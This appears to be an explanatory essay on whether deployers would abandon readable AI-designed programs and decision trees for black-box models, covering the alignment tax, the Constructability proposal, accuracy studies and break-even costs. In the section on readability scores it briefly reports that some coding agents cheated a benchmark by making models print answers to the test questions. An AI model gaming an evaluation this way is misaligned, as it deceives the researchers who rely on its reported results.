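# Whether Competitive Pressure Would Push Deployment Back to Black-Box Models

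## What a transparent artifact is, and the argument that competition would displace it

A transparent artifact is a system that an AI model designs and that people can read and check before they use it. It may be an ordinary computer program, a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) or an additive model (a formula that scores each input separately and adds up the scores). Some AI safety researchers have proposed using the most capable general models, called frontier models, only to build transparent artifacts, which would then do the day-to-day work. All current frontier models are black-box models, which means people can observe their outputs but cannot follow their reasoning from their internals.

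Whether such an arrangement could last depends on deployers (the firms, agencies and armed forces that use the systems). Any of them could switch back, meaning replace all or part of a readable system with a stronger opaque one. There is a simple argument that competition would force them to.

### Sorting email in two ways

Suppose a company receives thousands of customer emails a day and wants each to reach the right desk. It can have a language model label every email, or it can ask the same model once to write a program that sorts them. The program might have a few dozen rules, such as one that sends an email to the returns desk if an order number appears near the word "refund". An employee can read the rules, notice that questions about refund policy also end up at returns, and correct the line responsible.

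If the model sorts the emails itself, the employee has no such line to correct. The company can ask the model why it labelled an email as a complaint and will get a fluent answer. But that answer is a post-hoc explanation, produced after the fact, and may not match how the model arrived at the label. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) raises this problem for this kind of labelling work, and adds that small changes in the wording of the instructions can change the labels.

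Design-time use means asking the model only for the program. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The ALCHEmist* on spam filtering and other labelling tasks. To label 7,569 medical documents, they replaced one GPT-4 request per document with ten requests for labelling programs, which cut the bill from over $1,200 to 70 cents. Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, describe a user who has a table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife and wants to know which species cause the most damage. The model receives only a description of the columns and writes a few lines of code. The user runs the code on their own machine, checks its assumptions, such as counting a missing cost as zero, and keeps it to use on next year's file without the model. A readable program still needs someone to maintain it. This one stops with an error if someone renames a column,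 but if someone starts recording costs in thousands of dollars, it keeps running and gives wrong answers.

Transparent artifacts may suit plenty of office work. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Compiled AI* that many business workflows "require intelligence to design but not to execute repeatedly". Their system puts each generated program through a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known correct answers before the program goes live. For badly scanned invoices, they let the program call a language model to extract the fields in a fixed format. This is one form of hybrid system, in which a transparent artifact handles part of the work and a black-box model handles the rest.

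The program can fall short of the model in two ways. The accuracy gap is the difference in performance on the same task. If the model sorts 970 emails in a thousand correctly and the program sorts 940, the gap is three percentage points. The generality gap is the difference in the range of tasks each can do without being rebuilt. If customers start writing in Portuguese, or the company wants draft replies as well, it can give the model a new instruction but has to rebuild the program. An artifact can have no accuracy gap and still have a wide generality gap. How much the generality gap matters depends partly on how cheaply a coding model can write the next artifact.

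The accuracy gap varies widely from task to task. On spam in text messages, Huang and colleagues measured an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.900 for the program route and 0.907 for direct labelling. On judging whether Yelp reviews were favourable, the program route reached 57.5% accuracy, against 84.5% for direct labelling. Much of the reason is probably that particular words tend to identify spam but often do not reveal a reviewer's verdict. The researchers trained small neural networks on each set of labels and scored those networks, so the figures measure the quality of the labels and not the programs running alone. GPT-3.5, which wrote the programs, is also now several generations old. More recently, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had coding models build readable rule sets one rule at a time from labelled examples.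 The results often beat the best existing rule-learning methods, and did so by large margins on text. Those methods also produce readable rules, so the finding shows that artifacts are improving but not how close they come to a black-box model.

### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what the company gives up if it keeps the program. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want, and the tax is the performance, money or time that a deployer gives up by choosing the safer system. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system. If the tax is maximal, the safe system is useless, so the deployer can only choose between deploying the unsafe system and deploying nothing.

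The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued in *Aligning adds time* (2017) that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than a corner-cutting one, or two years longer if that is less. One reason he gave was transparency. A careful project has to build extra parts for monitoring, and at many points its programmers "can't just toss in an enormous deepnet" because nobody could inspect it. According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the phrase first appears in a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky and described the tax as the cost "I incur if I insist on alignment".

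By early 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had turned the idea into an argument about markets. His *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, development expense, and delayed release. He argues that if several companies sell roughly equal models and one gives up some performance for safety, customers who care about that performance have a reason to leave, and even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was adopted less widely, though he grants that the products also differed in other ways.

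Leike also proposes measuring lost performance in computing power. If a safer model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match its rival, the tax is 100%. This conversion does not work for an artifact like the email program, which returns the same label however often the company runs it, so any improvement has to come from further work at design time.

There is a narrower technical usage that is easy to confuse with this one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

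Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre the model before safety training and θ_safe the model after it. Both terms describe the same black-box model at two stages. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from the research on such losses that developers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that one must cost the other. Neither work bears directly on artifacts, where the comparison is between two different kinds of system.

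A tax can also be negative. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred the company's early instruction-following models, which it had trained to be helpful, to untreated models of similar size. Artifacts have an obvious candidate for a negative tax in their running costs. Trooskens and colleagues calculate the number of uses after which a generated program becomes cheaper than calling the model each time:

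n* = G / (r_model − r_program),

where G is the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) that it takes to generate the program, and each r is the number consumed per use. In their test on simple function calls G was 9,600 and the program then used none, so the break-even point came at about 17 uses. At a thousand uses, the program had consumed one fifty-seventh of the tokens. A company with thousands of emails a day would pass that point within minutes. What it pays in accuracy it may get back, or more than get back, in its computing bill.

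### The Constructability proposal

The 2024 post *Constructability* proposes replacing frontier models with artifacts on a large scale. Segerie and Gédéon, who wrote it at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety centre, label it armchair reasoning. They would build a minimal general AI, confine it to a laboratory and use it only to produce safe artifacts. The artifacts would be "plainly coded" AIs, with small neural networks where ordinary code proves too hard. Many specialised systems would work together instead of a single all-purpose one, so a household robot would have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog.

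The method borrows from how software companies already work. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a "pull request", which colleagues inspect before the change goes in. In the proposal, a powerful coding model submits the requests. Because nobody can guarantee that this model is safe, the laboratory keeps it confined and releases only code that has passed a human audit. Before the audit, language models review each change, automatic tests check each module separately, and the system practises in simulation. The proposed standard is the database program SQLite, which reportedly has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. If a program for scoring job applications had started marking down signs that the applicant is a woman, a reviewer could find the code responsible and delete it without retraining anything.

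Their grounds for hope are older hand-written systems, such as the chess engine Stockfish, and a small prototype of their own that recognises daisies. They do not expect plain code to produce more powerful AI than deep learning does, but they hope it will have advantages in speed and in how easily people can modify the result.

The authors make their most relevant admission under "possible concerns". Laboratories would have to refrain from using their powerful models directly in the world, which the authors write "seems very unstable", and the world does not appear to them to be heading that way. They propose a multinational agreement to keep all powerful AIs boxed in laboratories, and defend it by saying they would think such coordination necessary even without their plan.

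That may be a fair comparison between safety plans, but it gives a deployer no reason to hold back, and this plan depends on restraint more than most. A laboratory that aligns a frontier model can sell it, whereas under Constructability the strongest product is never released, even though everyone knows it exists. The authors also sought a grant to develop the idea. At least one supporter offered money, but the application page on Manifund, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, lists the project as not funded.

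### The argument in five premises

The authors leave their worry at a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Transparent artifacts trail the best black-box models.
2. The gap is worth money or power.
3. A deployer can capture that value by switching alone.
4. Transparency brings no advantage large enough to offset it.
5. No rule or agreement prevents the switch.

If all five conditions hold for a deployer on a given task, that deployer has a strong reason to switch back to a black-box model. Leike's account of markets includes most of these conditions: customers notice a performance loss, care about it, and can go to a competitor, and nobody enforces a common standard. He adds that even a monopolist has this incentive, because a weaker product is worth less to its buyers.

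Someone who denies that artifacts trail frontier models has to show parity only on the task in question, but that parity has to last as frontier models improve. Better frontier models should also write better artifacts, so the gap could widen or narrow. Segerie and Gédéon regard this as the crux of their proposal. They ask whether general, human-like performance requires a large neural network, or whether enough programming effort could reproduce it in readable parts. By their count, IBM's Watson, which beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, took roughly 100 person-years. They cite a forecast that by 2030 a single AI developer could run the equivalent of 1.8 million years of work, which is more than their estimate for all of Google's code. But that much effort helps only if more programming can solve the problem, and they concede that writing a program to beat the Go-playing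 network AlphaZero might be far harder than writing Google's software. A commenter on Manifund liked the general direction but thought fully plain-coded systems were impractical for the kinds of AI that cause the most concern.

A real gap can also matter very little. Thirty more misdirected emails in a thousand may take a clerk a quarter of an hour to sort out. The same three points could be worth a fortune in lending or decide a battle in war. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates contests decided by performance from those decided by cost or by who arrives first, and notes that if cutting ethical corners brings only small gains, it decides the outcome only where competition is extremely intense. An artifact that loses on performance may win on cost. Anyone who rejects the second premise therefore has to say which sort of contest the deployer is in.

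Denying the premise about switching alone requires showing that a firm gains nothing by being the only one to switch. Perhaps buyers cannot tell the difference in quality, the model's supplier takes the whole gain in its price, or the cost of rebuilding everything that depends on the old system cancels the gain. Showing that an industry would be no better off once every firm had switched is not enough, because each firm might still gain by moving first and lose by staying behind.

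Transparency might be commercially worthwhile if customers will pay more for a system that auditors can read, if courts or insurers treat its owner more leniently, or if engineers find its faults sooner. Rejecting the fourth premise requires identifying such a benefit and showing that it outweighs the loss from the gap, and that a black-box model with a plausible post-hoc explanation could not provide it just as well.

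Constructability accepts that no rule currently prevents deployers from returning to black-box models, and sets out to create one. The rule would work only if it covered the deployers who are tempted to switch, someone could detect a breach, and the penalty exceeded the gain. Detection is difficult even in the email case, because a customer whose message reaches the right desk cannot tell whether a program or a model routed it.

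One false premise is enough to keep a transparent artifact in use, but the premises are not independent. As the accuracy gap widens, the extra accuracy becomes worth more, the benefits of transparency have more to outweigh, and any agreement comes under greater strain. According to LessWrong, Christiano describes two general responses to an alignment tax, accepting it or reducing it. Reducing it, here by narrowing the accuracy gap, eases all of these pressures together.

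A deployer could also combine the two approaches. The email company could keep its program for the messages the rules plainly cover and pass the doubtful ones to a language model. This would recover much of the lost accuracy at little expense, and the black-box model would decide exactly the cases that the readable rules could not settle.

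## How far generated artifacts trail black-box models in accuracy

The first premise, which many practitioners take for granted, is that transparent artifacts are less accurate than the best black-box models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for years that this is false for a large class of problems, including many in medicine, lending and criminal justice.

### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

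Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable, particularly when the data come in meaningful columns such as age or income. She reprints a chart from the American defence research agency DARPA in which accuracy falls steadily as models become easier to explain. The chart does not plot real data, and its axes have no units.

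Her own examples suggest the opposite. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether the police will arrest someone again, takes more than 130 inputs, but three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. When she worked on forecasting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came after the power engineers saw a simple model, because their comments exposed faults in the data.

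Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this happens. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If L(f) is the error rate of a model f, and L* is the lowest rate that any model achieves, the models within a margin ε of the best form the set

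{ f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

With a margin of one percentage point, the set includes every model that makes at most one extra mistake per hundred cases. Rudin argues that a large set like this probably contains a simple model. It will include clusters of complicated models that differ only slightly from one another, and a wiggly curve usually has a smoother one close to it that gives nearly the same predictions.

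The set of models with nearly equal accuracy tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning the same inputs can lead to different results. For example, two people of the same age with the same criminal record may behave differently after release. No model can predict the random part, and a complicated one tends to fit accidents in its training data and do worse on new cases. Images have little of this noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language, but says they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems.

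So even on her account, the premise is true of some tasks. Her argument also requires that simple functions can imitate complicated ones, and whether they can depends on the task too. A human reader can usually tell spam from ordinary messages and a good review from a bad one, so neither task is very noisy. Yet the program route that Huang and colleagues tested worked well on spam and poorly on Yelp reviews.

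Somebody also has to find the simple model. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was grading CART, his own 1984 algorithm, which chooses each split by a rule of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Computers can now find small, accurate trees within minutes, but the search still adds training time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which explicitly optimise for small models take significantly longer to train. A deployer spends that extra time only once, at design time. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that there is "often no excuse" to keep using black boxes now that software can search the whole set of good models.

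Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), tested how accurate readable models are and how well people understand them. They trained seven kinds of model on each of two tasks, flagging Portuguese pupils at risk of failing and flagging houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000. On both tasks, the best black-box model's share of correct answers was less than one percentage point higher than the best readable model's.

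The researchers assumed, however, that the county could inspect only a quarter of the houses. The county therefore needs to know what share of the top-ranked quarter really are expensive. On this measure, the best black-box model scored 85% and the best readable one 78%. If the county ranked all 21,600 houses in the data this way, using the readable model would lead to roughly 380 more wasted visits. For the pupils, the two kinds of model tied at 77%. The gap between the same models can therefore be negligible or substantial, depending on which measure matches the deployer's job.

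In the other half of the study, Bell and colleagues tested whether readable models are easier to understand. They had 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property each use one black-box model and one readable one. Participants tried to predict the model's output for a given pupil or house and to name the model's most important feature. Overall, the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of model, and participants rated the readable ones as more confusing. People who saw a decision tree often picked the feature at the top of the diagram, whether or not it mattered most.

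The sessions lasted about ten minutes, and every participant received a summary of which features mattered. Predicting an output is also a different skill from finding a fault, and an engineer with the email program can still find a bad rule and delete it. But the result suggests that publishing a model's workings may do little for the people who use it every day.

### Letting a language model write the features

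Simple models have traditionally done badly on raw pictures, text and game positions. A decision tree that receives only the contents of a chessboard's 64 squares is bad at judging who is winning, because one square reveals almost nothing about that. Even a very small tree does much better than chance if it receives a single useful number, such as the difference in total piece value between the two sides. People used to devise such numbers, called features, by hand, but neural networks learn their own, in a form that nobody can easily read.

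In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) have a language model write features as short Python functions. Decision trees then combine these features to make predictions without the language model. Poesia and Sampaio call these predictors LeaPR models and offer two ways to build them.

In the first, called F2, the language model proposes ten functions at a time. The software trains a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions it averages) on all the functions so far and measures how much the forest relies on each. It then shows the language model the most useful functions and a random selection of the others, with their scores, and prompts it for ten more. This repeats for 100 rounds.

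The second method, D-ID3, grows a single tree. At each step, the software finds the branch that accounts for the most error. It gives the language model the decisions leading to that branch and some of the examples that end up there, with their correct answers, and asks for functions that would separate them. It then keeps the function and threshold that split the examples most cleanly, and repeats the process for up to 1,000 steps. With both methods, the researchers finish by training a forest of 500 trees on the collected functions.

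For chess, an early function adds up the value of the pieces in six lines of code. A later one, which takes 51 lines, measures how close each side's pawns are to promotion by summing

1 / (1 + steps to promotion)

over the pawns, with extra weight for those that no enemy pawn can stop. The researchers trained the models to reproduce the winning chances that the chess engine Stockfish assigns to a position. They then had each model choose moves by comparing the positions that would result, and counted how often it picked Stockfish's own choice. The rival was a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 270 million parameters.

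| Method | Positions used in training | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 11.4% |
| Random forest on the raw board | 200,000 | 14.5% |
| LeaPR (D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini) | 200,000 | 33.5% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 30.3% |
| Transformer | 500 million | 58.5% |

The artifact scored slightly higher than the smaller transformer run after training on 250 times less data. But ten times more data nearly doubled the transformer's score, while Poesia and Sampaio saw negligible benefit from training their forests on more than 200,000 positions. A version of the transformer that scores moves directly and was trained on 15 billion examples reached 63.5% and plays at grandmaster level.

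On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the best LeaPR model classified 88.5% correctly and the best neural network 90.9%. A random forest that received only the raw pixels, with no help from a language model, scored 88.3%, so the generated functions added almost nothing. The task is too easy for the narrow gap between LeaPR and the neural network to show much about harder tasks. The method was also at a disadvantage here, because the language model received only the names of the garments and had to infer how they would look.

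Segerie and Gédéon's prototype for the Constructability proposal is a harder test, though a very small one. To recognise one type of flower, they trained one tiny neural network to find petals and another to find the central disc, then combined them into a flower-head detector that was about 85% accurate. The complete system distinguished the flower from other images with 76% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A single small network they trained in the ordinary way scored 92%. Standard image models are far larger and would probably widen the gap.

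The gap was smallest in detecting AI-written text, where LeaPR's F1 score was 98.8, against 99.0 for Ghostbuster, a detector that relies on neural language models. Two of LeaPR's three most important functions examined quotation marks. In the dataset's essays and articles, human writers tended to use either all curly marks or all straight ones, while the AI-written texts often mixed them. A new model or a different word processor could remove that pattern, so the high score may reflect this dataset more than how well code can detect AI writing in general.

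Better designers may narrow some of these gaps. When Poesia and Sampaio replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini in D-ID3, accuracy on the clothing pictures rose from 83.8% to 88.5%, and agreement on chess moves rose from 17.2% to 33.5%. Both designers are now well behind the frontier. However, the weaker designer's chess model estimated winning chances slightly more accurately. Choosing a move requires ranking positions that differ by a single move, and a model whose estimates are close on average can still rank them badly.

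### Why the gap grows with data

The chess results fit a textbook way of breaking down a model's expected error after it has learned from n examples:

E(n) = N + A + S(n).

N is noise, which no model can remove. A is the error that the best possible member of a family of models would still make, such as the best possible tree of a given size. S(n) is the extra error that comes from having only n examples to learn from, and it shrinks as n grows. If one model is an artifact and the other a black box, the noise term is the same for both and cancels when we subtract:

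gap(n) = (A_artifact − A_black box) + (S_artifact(n) − S_black box(n)).

With few examples, the second bracket can favour the artifact, because the language model that writes it has already learned that passed pawns are valuable, while a network has to learn this from millions of positions. As data accumulate, this advantage fades and only the first bracket remains.

Much of LeaPR's accuracy gap comes from limits on what it can represent. It uses a limited number of functions, and each works directly from the raw input instead of building on the others. A deep network computes simple features, then combines them into more elaborate ones over many layers. Poesia and Sampaio consider this an important capability that LeaPR lacks. A large network can represent far more, so it keeps improving as it gets more data.

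Noise still matters even though N cancels, because it slows learning. A flexible model needs many more examples to separate a real pattern from chance, so its S(n) stays high and offsets its advantage in A. This restates Rudin's argument. A court with a few thousand noisy records may never have enough data for a neural network to be more accurate, while a chess program can generate as many clean examples as its owner will pay for.

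Kumar and colleagues compared their system, CLIPPER, with SLIPPER, a 1999 method that builds its rules by statistical search. For each new rule, CLIPPER shows a language model 100 examples, weighted towards cases that the earlier rules fail to explain. The basic version of CLIPPER had lower error than SLIPPER up to about 500 training examples. When some of SLIPPER's statistics were added to the prompt, CLIPPER had lower error at almost every training-set size, but SLIPPER was more accurate at 2,000 examples.

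To find out where the advantage came from, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories with arbitrary labels, and the average error rose. The language model had been using the meanings of those names. Such background knowledge is fixed, so it helps less as the number of examples grows. In this study, the advantage shrank even against a readable competing model.

This puts artifacts at a disadvantage at firms that collect large amounts of clean data. If the email company's staff record where each message should have gone, the company will soon have enough such data for a neural network to keep improving after a page of rules has stopped.

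### Tables, and who the strongest rival is

Much of the data in business and government is in tables, where generated artifacts come closer to black-box models in accuracy. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 a small set of tools for editing decision trees. The model could print a tree, cut off a branch, inspect the rows of data that reached a given point, and attach a new branch. It worked in cycles of writing code and reading the results, up to twenty per tree. Each tree took three to ten minutes to build and cost at most 30 cents.

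The researchers tried this on 17 datasets of up to 2,500 rows. The trees beat carefully tuned CART trees on all but one, where they lost by 0.1%. The black-box models in the comparison included TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables. The table below shows results for five of the datasets. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. RMSE measures the typical size of an error, so lower is better.

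| Dataset | Measure | Tuned CART | GPT-5's tree | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | AUC | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Hazelnut | AUC | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.988 |
| Insurance | RMSE | 4,494 | 4,440 | 4,717 |
| Concrete | RMSE | 7.65 | 7.28 | 4.00 |
| Airfoil | RMSE | 2.99 | 2.96 | 1.05 |

On the insurance data, the tree had the lowest error of any method, although the difference is well within the variation between runs. On the concrete and airfoil datasets, which record physical measurements and so should contain less noise than insurance costs, TabPFN cut the error by 45% to 65%. These results roughly match what Rudin's argument predicts.

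None of the black-box models in that comparison is a frontier model. The evidence suggests that the latest general-purpose model is not the strongest alternative to an artifact for a deployer with tabular data. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of GPT-4o agents with conventional automated machine learning, software such as AutoGluon that trains many standard models and combines the best. One agent analysed the columns, another proposed new features, a third retrieved similar past cases, and a fourth made the prediction.

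The agents were competitive on five well-known datasets that were probably in GPT-4o's training data. The researchers then tested them on six datasets released after its training cutoff. The agents' AUC was 0.809 against AutoGluon's 0.997 on postpartum depression data, and 0.731 against 0.915 on intensive care admissions. The agents trailed by less on three others, and no method did better than guessing on the sixth. The researchers suspect that much of the earlier success came from memorization.

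GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of the new datasets had more than 2,000 rows, so a current frontier model might do considerably better. It could also act as the designer, writing code to train an AutoGluon model that would make the decisions. Additional tests by Sanatizadeh and colleagues gave that arrangement some support. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, consistently beat the agents as the final predictor, while the language model was somewhat useful for identifying relevant columns.

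For tables, then, a deployer who abandons a readable artifact would probably do so for a specialised model such as TabPFN or AutoGluon. That would still count as switching back to a black-box model. But the specialised model's lead does not automatically grow with each new frontier model, which may also write better artifacts. Yakushev and colleagues found that on the harder datasets, it mattered which language model designed the trees. On the airfoil data, GPT-5's trees had an average error of 2.96, while those of four other language models had average errors between 3.6 and 4.0.

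There are two reasons for caution. Most of the datasets on which researchers test artifacts are public and old, so a designer's memory of them may inflate the artifacts' measured accuracy, as it did GPT-4o's. Good designers can also improve black-box models. When Yakushev and colleagues had GPT-5 build trees to correct TabPFN's predictions, the combined system was still opaque, but it beat TabPFN alone on ten of the 17 datasets.

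### What closing the gap costs in readability

*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the best result so far for artifacts on tabular data. The researchers had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex invent new kinds of model instead of only fitting existing ones. In each round, the agent edited one Python file that defines a model, ran two tests, and recorded the scores. A run typically lasted 50 to 200 rounds.

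One test measures prediction on 65 datasets. Singh and colleagues ranked all 483 models in the study on each dataset, averaged the ranks and divided by 483, so a lower number is better. The other test measures readability. They fit the model to artificial data, print its description as text, and give only that text to GPT-4o with a question. If the printed formula is

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01,

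the question might be what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are zero. The answer is 5.97. Other questions concern which inputs matter, or what input would produce a given output. The readability score is the share of 157 questions, none of which the coding agent had seen, that GPT-4o answers correctly.

Results for TabPFN and HingeEBM, a model Claude Code invented, suggest that the accuracy gap has almost closed. HingeEBM had a normalised rank of 0.19, placing about 92nd on average, while TabPFN had a rank of 0.16 and placed about 77th. HingeEBM's readability score was 0.71, compared with 0.17 for TabPFN, which means GPT-4o could answer four times as many questions about it.

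The appendix's description of HingeEBM makes the result less impressive than the figures suggest. The model first predicts with a formula built from bent lines. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of additive model, then corrects the formula's errors if it can explain more than a tenth of the remaining variation. The printed description omits the EBM, replaces the bent lines with straight ones, and is headed "Ridge Regression", the name of a different method. GPT-4o therefore read a simplified account of a model that works in another way, which is close to a post-hoc explanation.

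In four of the five most accurate models that Singh and colleagues highlight, the display similarly differs from the predictor, because a hidden forest or set of boosted trees makes part of the prediction. The fifth blends a simple model with others of that kind. Among the ten highlighted models, the most accurate one whose description mentions no such component has a rank of 0.48, about the middle of the field, which is a fairer comparison with TabPFN's 0.16. An EBM can itself be readable, so HingeEBM could in principle print both its stages, but the description would be much longer and would probably score worse.

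The readability score has weaknesses. When GPT-5.4 read HingeEBM, it answered only 50% of the original development questions, partly because this newer model declined to guess when the text lacked the information. Some coding agents also cheated by making their models print the answers to the development questions, which Singh and colleagues caught by testing with new questions. They designed the score for AI readers and say it is unclear how well it reflects what people can understand.

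The accuracy figures come from datasets that Singh and colleagues cut to at most 1,000 rows and 50 columns, although some of the originals had a million rows. Simple models do best on small samples, for the reasons above. Ranks also don't show margins, so a model that loses narrowly on every dataset can rank the same as one that loses badly.

Every part of a LeaPR model can be inspected, but a single chess model can contain up to 50,000 lines of generated code. At five seconds a line, a reviewer would need about 70 hours to read the code once, before starting on the 500 decision trees that combine the results. Each function is short and has a plain description, so a reviewer could check any one of them, but it is harder to follow how several hundred jointly produce a prediction. Rudin's standard for a simple model is that it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

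Poesia and Sampaio themselves used SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, to find out what their models relied on. It worked well in one case, a model that sorted photographs into land birds and water birds. The model was right about every land bird on a land background but only 84% of those on water. For one of the mistakes, SHAP pointed to functions whose descriptions mentioned vegetation, so the model was relying on the background. An engineer could delete those functions and retrain. Even a very large artifact therefore keeps part of its advantage over a neural network, which would have had no such descriptions.

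At the other extreme, CLIPPER's rule sets have a median length of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the settings, so anyone could read one quickly. Rule sets this short are enough for some work. When Kumar and colleagues had a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, write rules for extracting values from medical notes, the results were comparable to those from rules that a person had developed with Claude Fable 5.1, a far stronger model.

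Yakushev and colleagues tested how accuracy changed on three datasets when GPT-5 could return any model it liked instead of a single tree. On the fitness data, accuracy fell slightly. On the airfoil data, the error dropped from 2.96 to 1.62, which closed about 70% of the gap to TabPFN. On the third dataset, about annealing steel, the change closed about two thirds of the gap. Most of the gap on the airfoil and annealing tasks therefore came from requiring one readable tree.

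## How much economically valuable work narrow artifacts could take over

A deployer has reason to close an accuracy gap only if the extra errors cost more than the black-box model that would prevent them. An aircraft engineer might pay a lot to cut prediction errors by two thirds, while a company that sorts emails may not care about a few percentage points. So the argument's second premise, that the gap is worth money or power, can hold for some jobs but not others.

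### Work that suits an artifact

Artifacts do best on repetitive work, because a firm pays to build the program once and then uses it on every case. It also helps if someone can check the results. Whether a payment matches an invoice is easy to check, so a company can test a program on last year's invoices before relying on it, and can tell later if it starts to fail. The inputs also have to stay the same long enough to make the program worth building. A tax form changes once a year, on a date known in advance, whereas complaints about a new product can change within a week.

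Conventional software already does much of this work, including payroll and card payments. Coding models extend software to tasks whose rules were too numerous or too minor to justify a programmer's time, such as sorting the forty kinds of email that one company's customers send.

A narrow artifact is a poor fit for drafting an unusual contract or deciding what a research team should study next, because the designer cannot foresee what each case will need and has no set of correct answers to test a program against. Many jobs are partly suited to an artifact. In customer service, a handful of questions may make up most of the traffic, while the rest are problems that each come up once.

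### The break-even rule

Let F be the cost of building an artifact, including tests and human review. Let m be the cost of running the black-box model on one case, and a the cost of running the artifact. Let e_m and e_a be the shares of cases that the model and the artifact get wrong, and L the average loss from one error. Over n cases, the model costs

n(m + L·e_m)

and the artifact costs

F + n(a + L·e_a).

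Subtracting one from the other shows that the artifact is cheaper when

n[(m − a) − L(e_a − e_m)] > F.

The term m − a is the computing cost that the artifact saves on each case, and L(e_a − e_m) is the cost of its extra errors. A large enough n will repay F, but only if the saving is larger than the cost of the extra errors.

Suppose the program costs $20,000 to build and almost nothing to run, the model costs two cents a case, and the program makes one more error per hundred cases than the model.

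| Loss per error | Net saving per case | Cases needed to repay $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 cents | 1 million |
| $0.50 | 1.5 cents | 1.3 million |
| $1 | 1 cent | 2 million |
| $1.50 | 0.5 cents | 4 million |
| $1.90 | 0.1 cents | 20 million |
| $2 | Nothing | Never |

Above $2, the artifact loses money on every case.

The result depends heavily on the model's price. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) lists OpenAI's November 2025 price for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, two cents would have bought about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, enough for a long document and a page of reasoning. A short email needs perhaps 500 input tokens and 50 output tokens, which would have cost about a tenth of a cent.

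The email company's choice depends on that difference. Its program misdirects thirty more emails in a thousand than the model does. If a clerk on $20 an hour needs half a minute to redirect each one, an error costs about 17 cents, and the extra errors add half a cent to the average cost of handling an email. If a model call costs two cents, the program saves 1.5 cents per email and recovers its $20,000 cost after about 1.3 million emails. If a call costs a tenth of a cent, the extra errors cost more than the program saves, so the model is cheaper at any volume. The program could become the cheaper option again if a better designer narrowed the accuracy gap to half a percentage point.

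Cheaper construction helps only where the saving per case is positive. GPT-5 built the decision trees that Yakushev and colleagues tested for at most 30 cents each, so most of a $20,000 budget would pay people to specify the task, collect test cases and read the code. A firm could save much of that money by skipping the reading, but it would then have no reason to use a readable system. If F fell to $20, the break-even point at a loss of $1 per error would drop from 2 million cases to 2,000. At a loss of $3 per error, the artifact would still never recover its cost, because it saves nothing per case.

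The rule also covers work that changes. If the company has to rebuild its program whenever customers start asking about something new, n is the number of cases between rebuilds. If each version lasts for 100,000 emails, spending $20,000 on it is a waste of money, but spending $200 may not be. Cheap rebuilding can therefore make up for part of the generality gap.

When errors are expensive, computing costs hardly matter. The artifact's saving per decision, m − a, can offset an accuracy gap of at most (m − a)/L, where L is the cost of an error. If a wrong lending decision costs $10,000, a saving of two cents covers two extra errors in a million decisions. The artifact therefore has to match the model's accuracy almost exactly, and lending is one of the fields where Rudin argues that simple models can. The premise is much better supported for medical scans, because neural networks lead on images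 and a missed tumour costs far more than a bad loan.

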